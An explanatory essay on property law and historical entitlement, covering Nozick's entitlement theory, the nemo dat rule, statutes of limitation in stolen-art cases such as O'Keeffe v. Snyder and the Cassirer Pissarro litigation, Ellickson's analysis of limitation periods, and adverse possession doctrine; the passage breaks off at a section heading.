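# How Legal Systems Turn Historical Entitlement into Checkable Present Facts

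## What does it mean for ownership to depend on history?

Ownership is a right to a thing, which lawyers call title. People usually gain title through a past event, such as making the thing, buying it, inheriting it or receiving it as a gift. Suppose two neighbours live in identical houses, and each has a key and a deed. One may own their house while the other does not, because somebody forged a signature on a sale in 1950, and a visitor could not tell which by inspecting the houses. A right that depends on how people acquired a thing and passed it on is a historical entitlement, and most property rights are of this kind. Yet the courts, buyers and officials who must rule on these rights or rely on them can consult only what still exists, such as papers, registers, fences and the memories of living witnesses.

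### Nozick's entitlement theory

The best-known philosophical account of how ownership depends on history is in "Distributive Justice", a chapter of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His principle of justice in acquisition covers how a person may come to own something that nobody owned before. His principle of justice in transfer covers how owned things may change hands, allowing sale and gift but not theft or fraud. If everyone had always obeyed both principles, a person would be entitled to a holding only by justly acquiring it when it was unowned or by receiving it in a just transfer from somebody who was entitled to it. A buyer's entitlement therefore depends on the seller's, which depends on the previous seller's, and so on back to the first acquisition. Because real history is full of theft and enslavement, Nozick added a third principle, rectification, for repairing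 breaches of the other two, though he left open how far back the repairs should go.

Robert Nozick compared just transfers to valid steps in a proof, because a just transfer preserves the justice of holdings as a valid step preserves truth. The comparison fails at one point that matters a good deal for law. A conclusion is true if valid steps could lead to it from true premises, even if nobody ever took those steps. But whether holdings are just depends on how they actually came about. A thief's victims could have given him their goods as presents, but they didn't, so he is not entitled to the goods. Someone who finds today's holdings consistent with an honest past has therefore learned only that an honest past is possible.

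Nozick contrasted this view with what he called current time-slice principles, which judge a distribution only by who has what now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the weakness of these principles with three possible distributions of income among three people.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
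| Second distribution | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 |
| Third distribution | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 |

A rule that maximises total income selects the second distribution, and a rule that favours equality selects the first. The encyclopedia adds facts that the table leaves out. Under the second distribution, A is B's slave and C is the overseer. Under the first, B and C exploit A in much the same way for one week of every month. A is free only under the third, which neither rule selects.

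Strictly speaking, A's slavery is a fact about the present, and a fuller snapshot could include it. Nozick's more general argument is harder to escape. If one person has ten and another has five, the figures are the same whether the first person earned the extra five or stole it. Nor did he think it would help to keep a file of old snapshots. Two of them, taken a day apart, may show that a watch moved from one wrist to another, and leave open whether the first wearer gave it away or lost it to a pickpocket. (Designers of AI systems meet the same contrast when they choose between an objective that scores only the present situation and one that scores the whole sequence of events.)

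Nozick's most famous example suggests that an investigator can't work backwards from the overall shape of a distribution to whether people came by their holdings justly. He starts with whatever distribution seems just and supposes that a million people each pay twenty-five cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain ends the season with $250,000, far more than anyone else, and nobody has a complaint. Nozick aimed the example at theories that require holdings to fit a pattern, since free exchange keeps breaking the pattern. But it also means that honest dealing can produce almost any distribution, so how equal or unequal a distribution is provides poor evidence of whether anyone did wrong.

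Nozick declined to spell out the principles of his theory, calling each a "complicated truth". The philosopher G. A. Cohen challenged the theory with an example in which a rolling pin rolls downhill from one kitchen into another, where the neighbour innocently takes it for one he lost long ago. Nobody has acted unjustly, so Cohen thought Nozick had to call the neighbour the new owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the event must also be of a kind that conveys title. That seems right, but someone still has to list those kinds. Nozick left placeholders in his theory for each society's own conventions, and most societies have filled them in through property law.

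### Title, possession and the chain between owners

The neighbour with the rolling pin has possession of it but not title. In *The titling role of possession*, the economist Benito Arruñada follows the legal historian William Holdsworth in defining ownership as a right and possession as physical control. A tenant possesses a flat that the landlord owns, and a thief possesses a stolen bicycle. A passer-by can more or less see who possesses something, but not who has title to it.

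This difference helps to explain why even countries with digital land registries protect possession separately from ownership, although protecting owners would seem to be enough. *Ownership and Possession*, by the property scholar Thomas Merrill (2015), explains this puzzle by the effort it takes to get information. A stranger who comes across a parked car doesn't need to know who owns it, only that it isn't free to take, and can see that much from possession with almost no effort, whereas a buyer needs to know more.

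A buyer needs to know whether the seller has title, because nobody can transfer a better right than they hold. Lawyers call this rule nemo dat, from the Latin for "nobody gives what he does not have". The online law textbook Open Casebook gives a simple example, in which a landowner sells a plot to one buyer on Tuesday and sells it again to another on Wednesday. The second buyer gets nothing for her money because the seller no longer owned the land. Nemo dat is the legal counterpart of Nozick's rule about transfers. It makes every owner's position depend on a chain of title, the sequence of transfers through which the present holder claims ownership.

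In a real case from Haverhill, Massachusetts, the chain of ownership broke because a bank foreclosed before it held the mortgage. Pablo Rodriguez had mortgaged a property there in 2005. On June 29, 2006, U.S. Bank foreclosed, which means it sold the property to recover the loan, and it signed a deed transferring the property to itself as trustee for a pool of mortgages. But the bank did not receive the mortgage until July 21, twenty-two days later. In October it deeded the property to Francis Bevilacqua, who later asked a court to make Rodriguez either assert a claim or lose it for good. Nobody could find Rodriguez, and no rival appeared, but Bevilacqua still lost. In *Francis J. Bevilacqua, Third vs. Pablo Rodriguez* (2011), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that the bank had no power to sell on the day it sold, that the sale was void, and that the bank's later deed could not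 make Bevilacqua the owner.

A man had possession of a property and a deed in the public registry, but neither made him its owner. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court wrote that there is "nothing magical in the act of recording an instrument". The trial judge had explained, using an old joke, that if one recorded deed were enough, a person could record a deed to the Brooklyn Bridge, sue the true owner, and win if the owner failed to appear.

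### Getting the thing back or getting its value

According to Harvard Law School's *Massachusetts high court voids title when a buyer purchases property* (2011), the court suggested that Bevilacqua could still sue the bank, either for damages or to make it obtain a proper transfer from Rodriguez. So in a case like this, a legal system must decide both who has the better right and what that right is worth to its holder in practice.

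*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) introduced the standard vocabulary for the second decision. A property rule protects a right when anyone who wants it must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. A liability rule protects a right when someone may take or destroy it by paying a value that an outside body sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. The same house can fall under both rules, since a private buyer needs the owner's agreement, while a government that takes the land for a road only has to pay the official valuation. When property has ended up with the wrong person, the choice is between returning it and paying its value.

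Calabresi and Melamed's liability rule involves two parties, a holder and a taker, and the taker pays. Arruñada points out that a disputed sale involves three: an original owner, an innocent buyer, and a seller who had no right to sell. If the owner recovers the thing, the buyer has only a claim for money against the seller. If the buyer keeps it, the owner has that claim, and the buyer owes the owner nothing. Arruñada calls this second outcome a contract rule to distinguish it from the two-party liability rule. In both cases the money has to come from the seller. A claim against a large bank may be worth its full value, but a claim against someone like Scamalot, who has probably spent the money, may be worth nothing.

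Either rule also has drawbacks beyond the individual dispute. When owners can always recover their property, every buyer must worry about hidden defects in the seller's title, and trade suffers. When buyers can always keep what they bought, owners must worry that a stranger will sell their property without their knowledge, and they have less reason to invest in it. Most owners were once buyers and many will one day be sellers, so the same person stands to both gain and lose from either rule.

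### Why nobody can check the whole chain

Applied literally, nemo dat requires proof of every transfer back to the first. Louisiana law came close to requiring this. Anh Do (2025), in *Title Good Against the World*, describes how owners who had lost possession of their land had to prove an unbroken chain of title back to the sovereign, which in practice meant back to 1812, the year of statehood. In *Pure Oil Co. v. Skinner*, a case from the 1970s, the Skinner family claimed about an acre and a half. Their papers ran from the sovereign to 1858 and from 1874 onwards. The Simontons had possessed the land for more than ten years but had no deed capable of transferring ownership. The state supreme court ruled for the Simontons because of the sixteen-year gap in the Skinners' papers, which was by then more than a century old.

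Justice Summers dissented, writing that courthouses had burned down with the deeds inside them, so the court was in some cases demanding the impossible. Medieval lawyers called such a demand *probatio diabolica*, the devil's proof. In a later case, a Baptist church showed a 1906 deed and a 1937 tax sale, but lost to two trespassers who had been on its land for about two years. The judges said they doubted the wisdom of the rule and applied it only because they had to.

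A gap in the records does not necessarily mean a gap in the title. The Skinners' predecessors may well have bought the land properly between 1858 and 1874 and left no surviving document. The Louisiana rule was meant to give history as much weight as possible, but because hardly anyone could meet it, it in effect gave land to whoever occupied it.

Missing evidence is only half of the trouble, because a single real flaw spoils everything that comes after it. Malta's Court of Appeal restated the point in *Mifsud v Camilleri*, a dispute over a strip of land that Chambers' *The burden of proof in the actio rei vindicatoria* reported in May 2026: later sales cannot cure a defect at the root. A little arithmetic shows how quickly the risk builds up. Suppose a house has changed hands 50 times, and each transfer had a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, independently of the others. The chance that every transfer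 was sound is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605,

or about 61%. Each sale was 99% safe, and there is still a chance of nearly two in five that something went wrong somewhere. At 69 transfers a flaw becomes more likely than not.

A buyer who investigates the last ten transfers and finds them all sound raises the chance of a clean chain only from 61% to 67%, because 40 older transfers remain unexamined (0.99^40 ≈ 0.67). If a rule of law cancelled every flaw older than those ten transfers, the chance of good title would rise from 61% to about 90% before anyone searched (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), and finding all ten sound would then make good title certain.

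The 1% is an illustration, and real flaws are not independent. A bank that forecloses too early on one house has probably done it to others, and one fire can destroy a whole county's deeds. Because flaws cluster, more chains are entirely clean than the formula predicts, but one error or accident can damage many titles at once. Christopher Vaccaro recalled in the trade paper *Banker & Tradesman* that the Bevilacqua decision threatened to undo hundreds, perhaps thousands, of sales.

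### Replacing the past with a test in the present

The law therefore has to replace an open-ended inquiry into the past with a limited test of facts that people can check now. It also has to decide who loses when the test conflicts with the true history. All three of these jurisdictions have done some version of both.

Even the strict Maltese court did not require claimants to trace title back forever. A claimant can show that they or a predecessor gained ownership by possessing the land for ten or thirty years, depending on the circumstances, which removes any earlier defects in the title. Louisiana changed its rule in 2023. The Louisiana Legislature's *Proof of ownership of immovable* requires a claimant to prove ownership in full only against someone who has possessed the land for ten years, or for one year after starting in good faith with a document of the kind that transfers ownership.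 Against anyone else, the claimant needs only a better title than the opponent's. A few recent facts about possession now determine how much history a court needs to hear, although an owner who sues a ten-year squatter can still face the devil's proof.

In *An Act Clearing Titles to Foreclosed Properties*, the Massachusetts Legislature protected people who buy foreclosed property at arm's length, a group that excludes the foreclosing lender and its affiliates. Vaccaro explains that former owners generally have three years to sue to challenge the foreclosure, counted from an affidavit about it. The flaw in such a chain of title is as real as it was in Bevilacqua's, but after three years the act moves the loss from a buyer who did nothing wrong to a former owner whose home a bank may have had no right to sell.

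Legal systems mainly use four devices to turn historical entitlement into facts that can be checked in the present. A limitation period bars an owner's claim if it is not brought within a set time. Adverse possession, one of a wider family of rules called acquisitive prescription, makes a person the owner of another's property after they have held it openly and without permission for a set period. Protection of the good-faith purchaser lets a buyer who paid value, without notice of anyone else's better right, keep the thing in certain circumstances even against the true owner. Public records either preserve transfer documents as evidence of ownership (deed recording) or confer ownership through the register entry itself (title registration).

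## Why do claims to recover property expire, and after how long?

The limitation period is the simplest of these devices, because a judge who finds that a suit was filed too late doesn't have to work out who sold what to whom in 1858. But the judge must still determine when the period began, and many of the hardest cases, including the best-known ones about stolen paintings, depend on that date.

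### How the clock runs

The time limit starts to run when the claim accrues, which is when the owner first has a right to sue somebody. If a neighbour fences off part of a field, that is normally the day the fence goes up. For stolen goods, the traditional American starting point is the theft itself (Lazerow 2022, *Adverse Possession of Art*). Under that rule, an owner who was abroad and discovered the theft a year later has already lost a year of the time allowed for suing.

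Some events pause the limitation period, which lawyers call tolling. In many places the period does not run while the owner is a child, or while the possessor fraudulently conceals the property or stays out of the court's reach. A six-year period that starts in 2010 and pauses for two years ends in 2018 instead of 2016. Other events restart the period. Under England's Limitation Act 1980, the owner of unregistered land generally has twelve years to sue a squatter, but if the squatter signs a letter acknowledging the owner's title before those years run out, a new twelve-year period starts from that letter.

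Once the time limit passes, the owner can no longer sue but may still own the property. If expiry bars only the remedy, the owner keeps title but cannot get the property back, and the possessor cannot safely sell it. If expiry also ends the owner's right, the possessor gains title. The New Jersey Supreme Court took the second view in *O'Keeffe v. Snyder* (1980), a case about three paintings. The court conceded that the words of the statute bar only the remedy, but held that the possessor nevertheless becomes the owner. Lazerow concluded that California law is too unclear to tell whether a person can become the owner of goods in this way.

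A possessor who has gained title can also sue to recover the property. Lazerow cites an 1809 US Supreme Court decision in which a man who had held an enslaved person for five years could recover that person from somebody who had bought at a sheriff's sale. Under Nozick's theory, neither side would have had a valid claim. The distinction between remedy and right also affects what a legislature can do if it later regrets a deadline. Taking back a title that has already passed to somebody else looks more like confiscation than restoring a right to sue does.

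### From a fixed date to a rolling period

Medieval England limited claims by a fixed date instead of a number of years. According to Lazerow, landholders were at first safe if they could prove possession since the death of Henry I in 1135. The law later moved the date to 1154 and then to 1189, when Richard the Lionheart was crowned. Parliament chose 1189 in 1275 and then left it unchanged, so the period a claim could cover grew from 86 years to 350 by 1539.

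Parliament switched to a period of sixty years in 1540, and to twenty in 1623. The difference is easy to write down. With a fixed date D, a claim about something that happened in year w stays open for ever if w is later than D. With a rolling period of L years, the claim is open in year t only while

t − w ≤ L.

Every claim therefore eventually expires, without anyone having to update a cutoff date. A fixed date excludes much of history when the legislature sets it, but the span of history a court may have to consider then grows by a year every year.

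### What the deadline is for

Lawyers usually defend time limits by arguing that evidence decays, people need to rely on things as they are, and owners should look after their own rights. These reasons all hold for some claims.

Evidence decays over time. The painter Georgia O'Keeffe noticed in 1946 that three of her pictures were missing from a New York gallery, but according to Quimbee's *O'Keeffe v. Snyder* she did not report a theft until 1972. In 1976 she sued Barry Snyder, a dealer who had bought the pictures from Ulrich Frank. Lazerow records Frank's claim that they had been in his father's summer house since the early 1940s, as a gift or a purchase. If so, nobody stole them from the gallery in 1946. Thirty years later a court had little chance of finding out, and the New Jersey Supreme Court described the record as "fraught with factual conflict".

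Lost evidence usually hurts the claimant first, because the claimant has to prove the case. An owner with no evidence left would lose even without a deadline. The deadline matters when the owner's evidence has outlasted the possessor's, which is a fair worry, but also when both sides still have good evidence. Both sides had good evidence in the long Cassirer litigation over a Paris street scene by Camille Pissarro that now hangs in Madrid. Bea and Callahan (2024), in *Cassirer v. Thyssen-Bornemisza Collection Foundation*, note that the Nazis' theft of the painting in 1939 is undisputed and that a court confirmed the victim's ownership in 1954.

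One reason claims expire is repose, or freedom from old claims. A family that has lived in a house for thirty years has arranged its life around it, and a buyer who can't assume the apparent owner is the real one has to pay for a long search. This argument is strong for people who acquired the property honestly and weak for people who knew they had no right to it, but a plain time limit protects both equally. Some laws treat them differently. Under England's Limitation Act 1980, time never runs in a thief's favour. The six-year limit for recovering stolen goods starts only when somebody buys them in good faith, and when it ends, so does the original owner's title.

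A deadline can only encourage diligence in owners who know they have a reason to act quickly. Lilly Neubauer, the Pissarro's owner, claimed it on time in 1948, but by then she and the other parties believed it had been lost or destroyed in the war. No deadline would have led her to search in St. Louis, where the painting was in a private collection from 1952 to 1976. It is more reasonable to aim a deadline at owners like O'Keeffe, who waited 26 years to report a theft she knew about. A deadline also gives a dishonest possessor a reason to hide the property until time runs out, so a rule meant to make owners look harder may also make their property harder to find.

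### Where the clock starts for stolen art

Lazerow found that over the last quarter-century American disputes about long possession of goods have overwhelmingly concerned art, whereas before the Second World War people also fought over pianos and horses. One reason is that litigation has become expensive. Lazerow also suspects that cars, boats and aircraft seldom lead to disputes because buyers check the registers and people use them in the open, while a stolen ring or fur coat is hard to find and hard to tell from others like it. A well-known painting is unique, so its owner can still identify it after fifty years, but a collector can hang it in a private house where nobody else will see it.

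The trial judge in O'Keeffe's case applied the traditional rule. According to vLex's *More on Adverse Possession*, the judge counted six years from the alleged theft, so the deadline passed in 1952, long before O'Keeffe knew whom to sue. This rule is attractive because it needs only one date, but it lets someone defeat the owner by hiding the picture for six years.

In *O'Keeffe v. Snyder*, New Jersey's highest court replaced the earlier rule with a discovery rule. Time starts when the owner discovers, or with reasonable diligence should have discovered, the facts needed to sue, including who has the paintings. O'Keeffe could use the rule only if she proved that she had looked for her paintings diligently, and the court sent the case back for a hearing on whether she had. Justice Handler dissented, objecting that an innocent artist had to prove her own vigilance while the law put no similar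 duty on the other side.

The court would have had to establish what a painter did about three missing pictures over some thirty years, whom she told, and what a careful person in the art world of the 1940s would have done. The discovery rule is fairer to owners than the theft rule, but it requires much of the historical inquiry that a time limit is supposed to avoid. The parties settled, and Lazerow reports a rumour that each took one painting and they sold the third to pay the lawyers.

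New York starts the limitation period even later, when an innocent buyer of stolen goods refuses the owner's demand to return them. The buyer has done nothing wrong under state law until then, so the owner has three years from the refusal to sue. *Solomon R. Guggenheim Foundation v. Lubell* (1991) concerned a Chagall gouache that disappeared from the Guggenheim Museum in the 1960s. The museum told neither the police nor other museums. The Lubells bought the picture from a gallery in 1967 and had it at home for almost twenty years before the museum traced it and asked for it back. The state's highest court declined to make the museum prove that it had searched, reasoning that such a duty would encourage the trade in stolen art.

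Against the thief, New York counts the three years from the theft, so a thief can, oddly, be safe from this kind of suit sooner than an honest buyer. A larger problem is that the owner controls when the three years begin for an honest buyer, so an owner who knows where a painting is could put off asking for it for decades.

New York courts handle late claims through laches, a defence that bars a claim after unreasonable delay. According to willstrustsestates.info's *The HEAR Act of 2025 Eliminates Laches and Other Non-Merits Defenses*, museums have had to show both that the claimant waited unreasonably long and that the wait harmed the museum, for example because people who knew about the sale had died. Laches has no fixed time limit, so a court can take account of a war or a possessor's concealment, but nobody can know in advance when a claim will be too old.

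Courts in New Jersey and New York therefore examine much the same facts, but differ mainly in who must prove them. In New Jersey, the owner must show diligence to get past the deadline, while in New York the possessor must show unreasonable delay and harm. When the evidence is gone, whoever must prove what happened usually loses, so the choice between these rules matters most in those cases.

Courts can also apply laches without examining the facts closely. In *Zuckerman v. Metropolitan Museum of Art*, a family sought Picasso's *The Actor*, which a relative had sold in 1938 after fleeing the Nazis. The museum had owned the painting since 1952, and the family first asked for it in 2010. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The New HEAR Act* explains that the federal appeals court for New York upheld a dismissal for laches at the opening stage of the suit, when a court considers only whether the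 complaint states a valid claim.

### The Pissarro in Madrid

The Cassirer case involved all of these choices. In 1939 a Nazi-appointed art dealer in Berlin made Neubauer sell him the Pissarro for 900 Reichsmarks as a condition of leaving Germany, and the money went into an account she could not use. The dealer traded the painting to another Jewish collector, from whom the Gestapo took it. In 1958, when the painting was presumed lost, Neubauer accepted 120,000 Deutschmarks from the German government as compensation. But it had survived and had passed through Los Angeles and St. Louis. Baron Hans Heinrich Thyssen-Bornemisza bought it in New York in 1976 for $275,000. The museum in Madrid has displayed it publicly since 1992, and a foundation set up by the Spanish state bought the baron's collection in 1993 for $350 million. In 2000 Neubauer's grandson, Claude Cassirer, learned that the painting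 was there. He asked for it in May 2001 and, after Spain refused, sued in California in 2005.

Whether he was in time depends almost entirely on the choice of rule.

| Rule | Clock starts | Length | Time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, with California's basic period for goods | 1939 | 3 years | 1942, before any pause for the war |
| Spain, possessor in good faith | 1993 | 3 years | 1996 |
| New York, demand and refusal | after May 2001 | 3 years | May 2004 at the earliest |
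| California, actual discovery, for claims against museums | 2000 | 6 years | 2006 |
| Spain, possessor who was an accessory to the theft | 1993 | 6 years, after a pause of 20 | 2019 |

When the period starts matters much more here than how long it lasts. Doubling California's basic three-year period would move the deadline from 1942 to 1945, while starting the original three years at discovery would move it to 2003.

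Under Spain's rules of acquisitive prescription, the museum's foundation became the owner in 1996 if it held the painting in good faith. That was four years before Cassirer knew where the painting was. If the foundation had known about the theft when it bought the painting, it would not yet have owned it when he sued. After a full trial on what the foundation knew in 1993, Judge John Walter found that it had no actual knowledge of the theft. Under Californian law, the foundation's knowledge would not have mattered, because a thief cannot pass good title even to an innocent buyer.

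The case therefore depended on which law applied. In January 2024 the federal appeals court for California, the Ninth Circuit, compared how much each government's policy would be harmed if the court applied the other's law. It concluded that Spain's would be harmed more, and so applied Spanish law. In an earlier ruling in the case, a court had noted that the painting spent less than a year in California and more than twenty in Madrid. Judge Callahan agreed with the result but wrote that it was at odds with her moral compass, and that Spain should have given up the painting.

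Eight months later, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2867* (2024) required courts to apply California law when a California resident or a resident's heir sues for stolen art. For property that people lost through political persecution, it gives claimants six years to sue from actual discovery, even if they should have known sooner, and it bars defences of laches, good-faith purchase and long possession. In March 2025 the US Supreme Court set aside the Ninth Circuit's decision because of the new statute. The Ninth Circuit's *Cassirer v. Thyssen-Bornemisza Collection Foundation* (2025) then returned the case to Judge Walter.

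The Holocaust Expropriated Art Recovery Act of 2016 gave claimants to Nazi-looted art six years from actual discovery to sue, but some courts continued to dismiss claims for laches or long possession. The U.S. Congress's *Holocaust Expropriated Art Recovery Act of 2025* (2026), which the president signed on April 13, 2026, barred every defence "based on the passage of time", naming laches, adverse possession and acquisitive prescription. According to Legilist's *Holocaust Expropriated Art Recovery Act of 2025*, the act removes a final filing date of December 31, 2026, but keeps the limit of six years from discovery.

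Neubauer's heirs now argue that the federal act settles the matter (Lufkin, *Challenges mounting to US laws enacted to aid recovery of Nazi-looted art*, 2026). The foundation is challenging the new statutes, and each side has asked Judge Walter to rule in its favour without a trial. He cancelled the hearing set for October 26, 2026, and Libertad Digital's *El Thyssen, a punto de perder una de sus joyas* (2026) reported the next day that the case was awaiting his judgment on the written arguments.

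In 2013 the Ninth Circuit rejected a constitutional objection that California's six-year rule for art intruded on foreign affairs (Justia's *Cassirer v. Thyssen-Bornemisza Collection*, 2013). Chambers' *Art and Cultural Property Law 2026* (2026) predicts that critics of the 2024 statute will raise foreign relations again, and will also object that California is applying its law to events that took place entirely elsewhere. The most serious objection rests on the difference between losing a remedy and losing a right. Midpage's *Cassirer v. Thyssen-Bornemisza Collection Foundation* (2015) summarises a ruling by the same district court that California could not revive the claim retroactively if that meant taking the painting from a foundation that already owned it, because this would deprive the foundation of property without due process.

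That objection works only if the foundation owned the painting. It had owned it since 1996 under Spanish law but never under Californian law, which would leave nothing to confiscate. The new statutes direct the court to the answer that favours the heirs, decades after the three-year period ended in Madrid. The heirs have much the better moral claim, but the best reason for a time limit was that possessors could rely on it, and they cannot do so if another country's legislature can cancel it long after it has expired.

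The new laws have time limits of their own, some of them unintended. The US Supreme Court has held that Congress may not make federal courts reopen final judgments. Transnational Litigation Blog reports that in July 2026 claimants against Hungary had 26 of their 28 claims sent back for reconsideration because their case was still open when the president signed the act. *Zuckerman* had probably closed too early for the family to benefit from the ban on laches. California gave people two years to refile claims that courts had already dismissed. Bharath (2026), in *New laws trigger a fresh legal fight over Nazi-looted art*, describes two suits from September 2026, one for Cranach's *Adam and Eve* at the Norton Simon Museum in Pasadena, and one for portraits of prisoners that Dinah Gottliebova Babbitt had to paint for Josef Mengele at Auschwitz. Lufkin (2026), in *Two Nazi loot claims may test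 California statute intended to remove roadblocks*, notes that the claimants filed both suits two days before the deadline.

### How long should the period be?

Lazerow observes that American law has given owners more time to claim mostly by starting the period later, and only sometimes by adding years. Choosing the right number of years is still a problem, particularly for land, where the owner at least knows where to look. Ellickson's *Adverse Possession and Perpetuities Law* (1986) treated the choice as a matter of adding up costs. He said he knew of no earlier economic analysis of how long these periods should be.

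He considered periods from zero to twenty years and asked how each would affect four groups.

- **Owners** pay to keep watch for intruders, worry about losing their land, and feel wronged if they do lose it. These costs fall steadily as the period gets longer.
- **Possessors** have costs shaped like a lazy U. If the period is very short, dishonest people waste effort hunting for land to take. If it is long, people who have put down roots spend years in doubt, and suffer more when a court evicts them. Ellickson put the low point at about five years.
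- **Buyers** would have to inspect the land almost on the day of purchase if a squatter could gain title in an hour. A year or so gives them ample time. After that their costs rise, because a longer period leaves more old claims alive and so requires a longer search of the records.
- **Courts** (and the people who pay to use them) face many cases when the period is short. With a long period they face fewer, but each requires them to reconstruct older events. Ellickson thought these costs were a minor part of the total.

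The best period is the one with the lowest sum. At that point an extra year would save owners exactly as much as it would cost everyone else. Invented numbers make the shape easier to see. Suppose that with a period of y years owners' costs are 100/y, and that all the other costs together are simply y. (This leaves out the extra trouble that very short periods cause for buyers and courts.)

| Period in years | Owners' costs | Other costs | Total |
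|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 6.7 | 15 | 21.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 50 | 2 | 50 | 52 |

The total is lowest at ten years, but the curve is flat around that point. Choosing five or twenty years adds only a quarter to the total, while choosing one year multiplies it by five. Ellickson's own curve was also lowest at about ten years and rather flat there. He thought five to fifteen years was about right, and that one year or fifty would be far off.

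He drew the curves that produced the ten-year figure "from intuition" and told readers not to take the exact number seriously. He knew from a 1978 count that 32 states had basic periods of five to fifteen years and the other 18 had periods of 18 to 30, and he admitted that knowing this might have influenced his drawing without his noticing. The match between his curve and the law of most states is therefore no evidence that those states chose good periods.

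This reasoning is more useful for showing which way the best period moves than for setting its exact length. The best period gets shorter as land becomes less costly to watch over. In the invented example, cutting owners' costs to a quarter, or 25/y, moves the minimum from ten years to five. Ellickson used this reasoning to explain why American periods had shortened. The standard period was once twenty years, as in the English statute of 1623, but 24 states had periods of ten years or less by 1978. He credited barbed wire, the aeroplane and other inventions with making land easier to watch and inspect. The same reasoning suggests that owners of paintings should have longer than owners of fields, because a picture in someone else's house is harder to find. In the example, raising owners' costs to 400/y lengthens the best period to twenty years.

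Ellickson's approach also supports giving honest possessors title sooner than dishonest ones, as Spain does, after three years rather than six. Eviction hurts people who believed the land was theirs more than people who knew it wasn't, and only the dishonest go looking for land to take. But he warned that having to prove what somebody believed might raise costs for buyers and courts. Litigation may be a small part of the costs for land in general, but the Cassirer case needed an entire trial on that question, and Lazerow cites a figure of €3.25 million for the Spanish foundation's legal fees by 2022.

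Ellickson deliberately leaves the value of the land itself out of the sum. If a squatter gains a plot worth $1,000,000, the owner's loss and the squatter's gain cancel out. This makes sense if the aim is to keep society's total losses low, but anyone who accepts Nozick's account of ownership will find it unjust, because only the owner had a right to the plot. Ellickson counts the injustice only through the distress it causes owners and their sympathisers, so an owner who never finds out about the loss adds nothing to the total.

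*Property Rights by Squatting* (Baker, Miceli and colleagues, 2001) tested the idea using data from 46 states. A short period for recovering property protects today's owner from an earlier owner with an old claim, but it also means that today's owner must act quickly to expel a squatter. On this view, the period should be shorter in states where old claims are the bigger danger and longer in states where removing squatters costs more. The paper found evidence consistent with this theory.

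That is better support than a curve drawn from intuition, but 46 states is a small sample. Many of them also started from the same twenty-year English rule and may have kept or changed it for reasons that had little to do with either risk. The finding concerns only the differences between states' periods, so all of the periods could still be too long or too short.

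## How can long possession make a trespasser the owner?

When the time limit for recovering land runs out, someone other than the owner has usually been living on it, farming it or fencing it in. Adverse possession makes that person the owner, without payment or the old owner's agreement. The idea is nearly four thousand years old. Sprankling (1994), in *An Environmental Critique of Adverse Possession*, finds a rough version in the Code of Hammurabi, under which a soldier who neglected his field lost it to anyone who had worked it for three years.

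Long possession ends the old owner's title and gives the possessor a new one that is good against everybody. Because the possessor does not take over the old title, long possession removes earlier defects, as it does in Malta.

### What the possessor has to show

American states word the test differently, but *Adverse Possession*, by the law professor Klerman, lists the usual requirements. Possession must be actual, open, exclusive, continuous and "hostile", and it must last for the full limitation period. "Hostile" means without the owner's permission and doesn't require ill will. Most of these requirements let a court rely on what people could see on the land, rather than on past events that may have left no trace.

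| Requirement | What a court looks for | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | Use of the land as an owner would use it | Proof of how the possessor acquired it |
| Open | Use that an attentive owner would notice | Proof that the owner knew |
| Exclusive | Other people stay out or ask first | Proof that nobody else had a share |
| Continuous | Use as steady as that kind of land calls for | Proof of an unbroken chain of title |
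| Without permission | No lease or other consent | Proof that the possessor was not holding the land for the owner |
| For the full period | A start date and enough years since | Everything that happened before that date |

Klerman reprints *Tieu v. Morgan*, a 2011 Oregon case about a strip of land three feet wide. Robert Stevens owned two neighbouring lots in Portland and put up most of the fence between them in 1984. Ten years later he sold the rear lot to his son James. Both believed the fence marked the boundary, but it stood three feet inside the front lot. James laid a sewer pipe along the strip and sold his lot to the Morgans in 1998. They spread gravel on the strip, extended the fence and ran a day-care business whose customers used the strip when dropping off children. Tieu had the front lot surveyed before he bought it from Robert in 2006. He tried to take down the fence in 2008,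 and the Morgans won the case that followed.

Using the strip to widen a driveway was actual possession, because an owner would use three feet of land beside a driveway that way. Wild land is harder to judge. Klerman contrasts a New York claimant, who lost after visiting occasionally to pick berries and hunt small game, with Alaskan claimants, whose summer visits to fish, pick berries and play counted as continuous use. Sprankling describes another New York case, in which the owner of 260 acres of forest lost the land to someone who hunted there and sometimes cut a few trees. He objects that an owner could easily miss such slight use, and that people who want to keep land wild may have to develop it to avoid losing it. He would exempt wild land from the doctrine. At the least, it seems unfair to treat a trespasser's use as a warning to the owner when a careful visit might not have revealed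 it.

A fence normally counts as open possession, but without a survey, an owner may not notice that it is a few inches over the boundary. In *Mannillo v. Gorski* (1969), steps and a concrete path extended 15 inches onto a neighbor's land. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that such a small encroachment counts as open only if the owner actually knows about it. It also said that if removing the concrete would be very costly, a court could make the owner sell the strip at a fair price. A forced sale would protect the owner by a liability rule instead of a property rule.

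The Morgans' possession was exclusive even though Robert sometimes drove his boat across the strip, because he asked their permission each time. His asking helped their claim, since it treated them as the owners. Possession can also be continuous despite long gaps, as when a family uses a summer house every summer.

A court can't tell whether a possessor had permission by looking at the land, because a tenant and a squatter may keep identical gardens. It still has to find out what the owner and the possessor agreed, perhaps decades ago. Permission also gives owners an easy defence. Klerman notes that the simplest way to stop an adverse possessor from gaining title is to tell them explicitly that they may stay.

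Oregon requires ten years of possession. The court counted from 1994 and held that the strip changed owners in 2004. Robert therefore no longer owned the strip, and could not transfer it, when he sold it to Tieu as part of the front lot two years later.

California requires only five years of possession, but the possessor must also have paid all the taxes on the land, as shown by the county tax collector's certified records. A clerk could apply this tax test easily and reliably, but it can exclude people who made an honest mistake about a fence. Nobody in California can pay tax on part of a parcel, so a family that had paid only the tax on its own lot would probably fail.

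### When the people on either side change

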